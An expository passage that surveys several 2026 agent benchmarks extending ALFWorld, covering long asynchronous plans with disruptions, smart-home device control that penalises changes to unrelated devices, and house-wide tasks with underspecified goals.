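Several tests from 2026 remove some of ALFWorld's difficulties and add others. *Robust Asynchronous Planning via Auto-Formalization* (2026) tests models such as Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on plans ranging from 5 to 100 linked actions. It also includes 140 problems in which something changes while the plan is under way, such as a step taking longer than expected or a tool becoming unavailable.

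In *SMH-Bench* (2026), the agent controls the devices in a simulated smart home. The right response may be a command, an answer, a question for the user or a rule that takes effect later. When the agent changes a device, it must leave unrelated devices unchanged. ALFWorld doesn't require this, so the agent in the heated-mug task succeeded despite leaving cupboards open all over the kitchen.

*TaskGround* (2026) introduces FullHome, which removes the search by giving the agent a description of the entire house along with a request. But the agent isn't told which objects matter or exactly what would count as success, so it has to work out the goal before it can plan.
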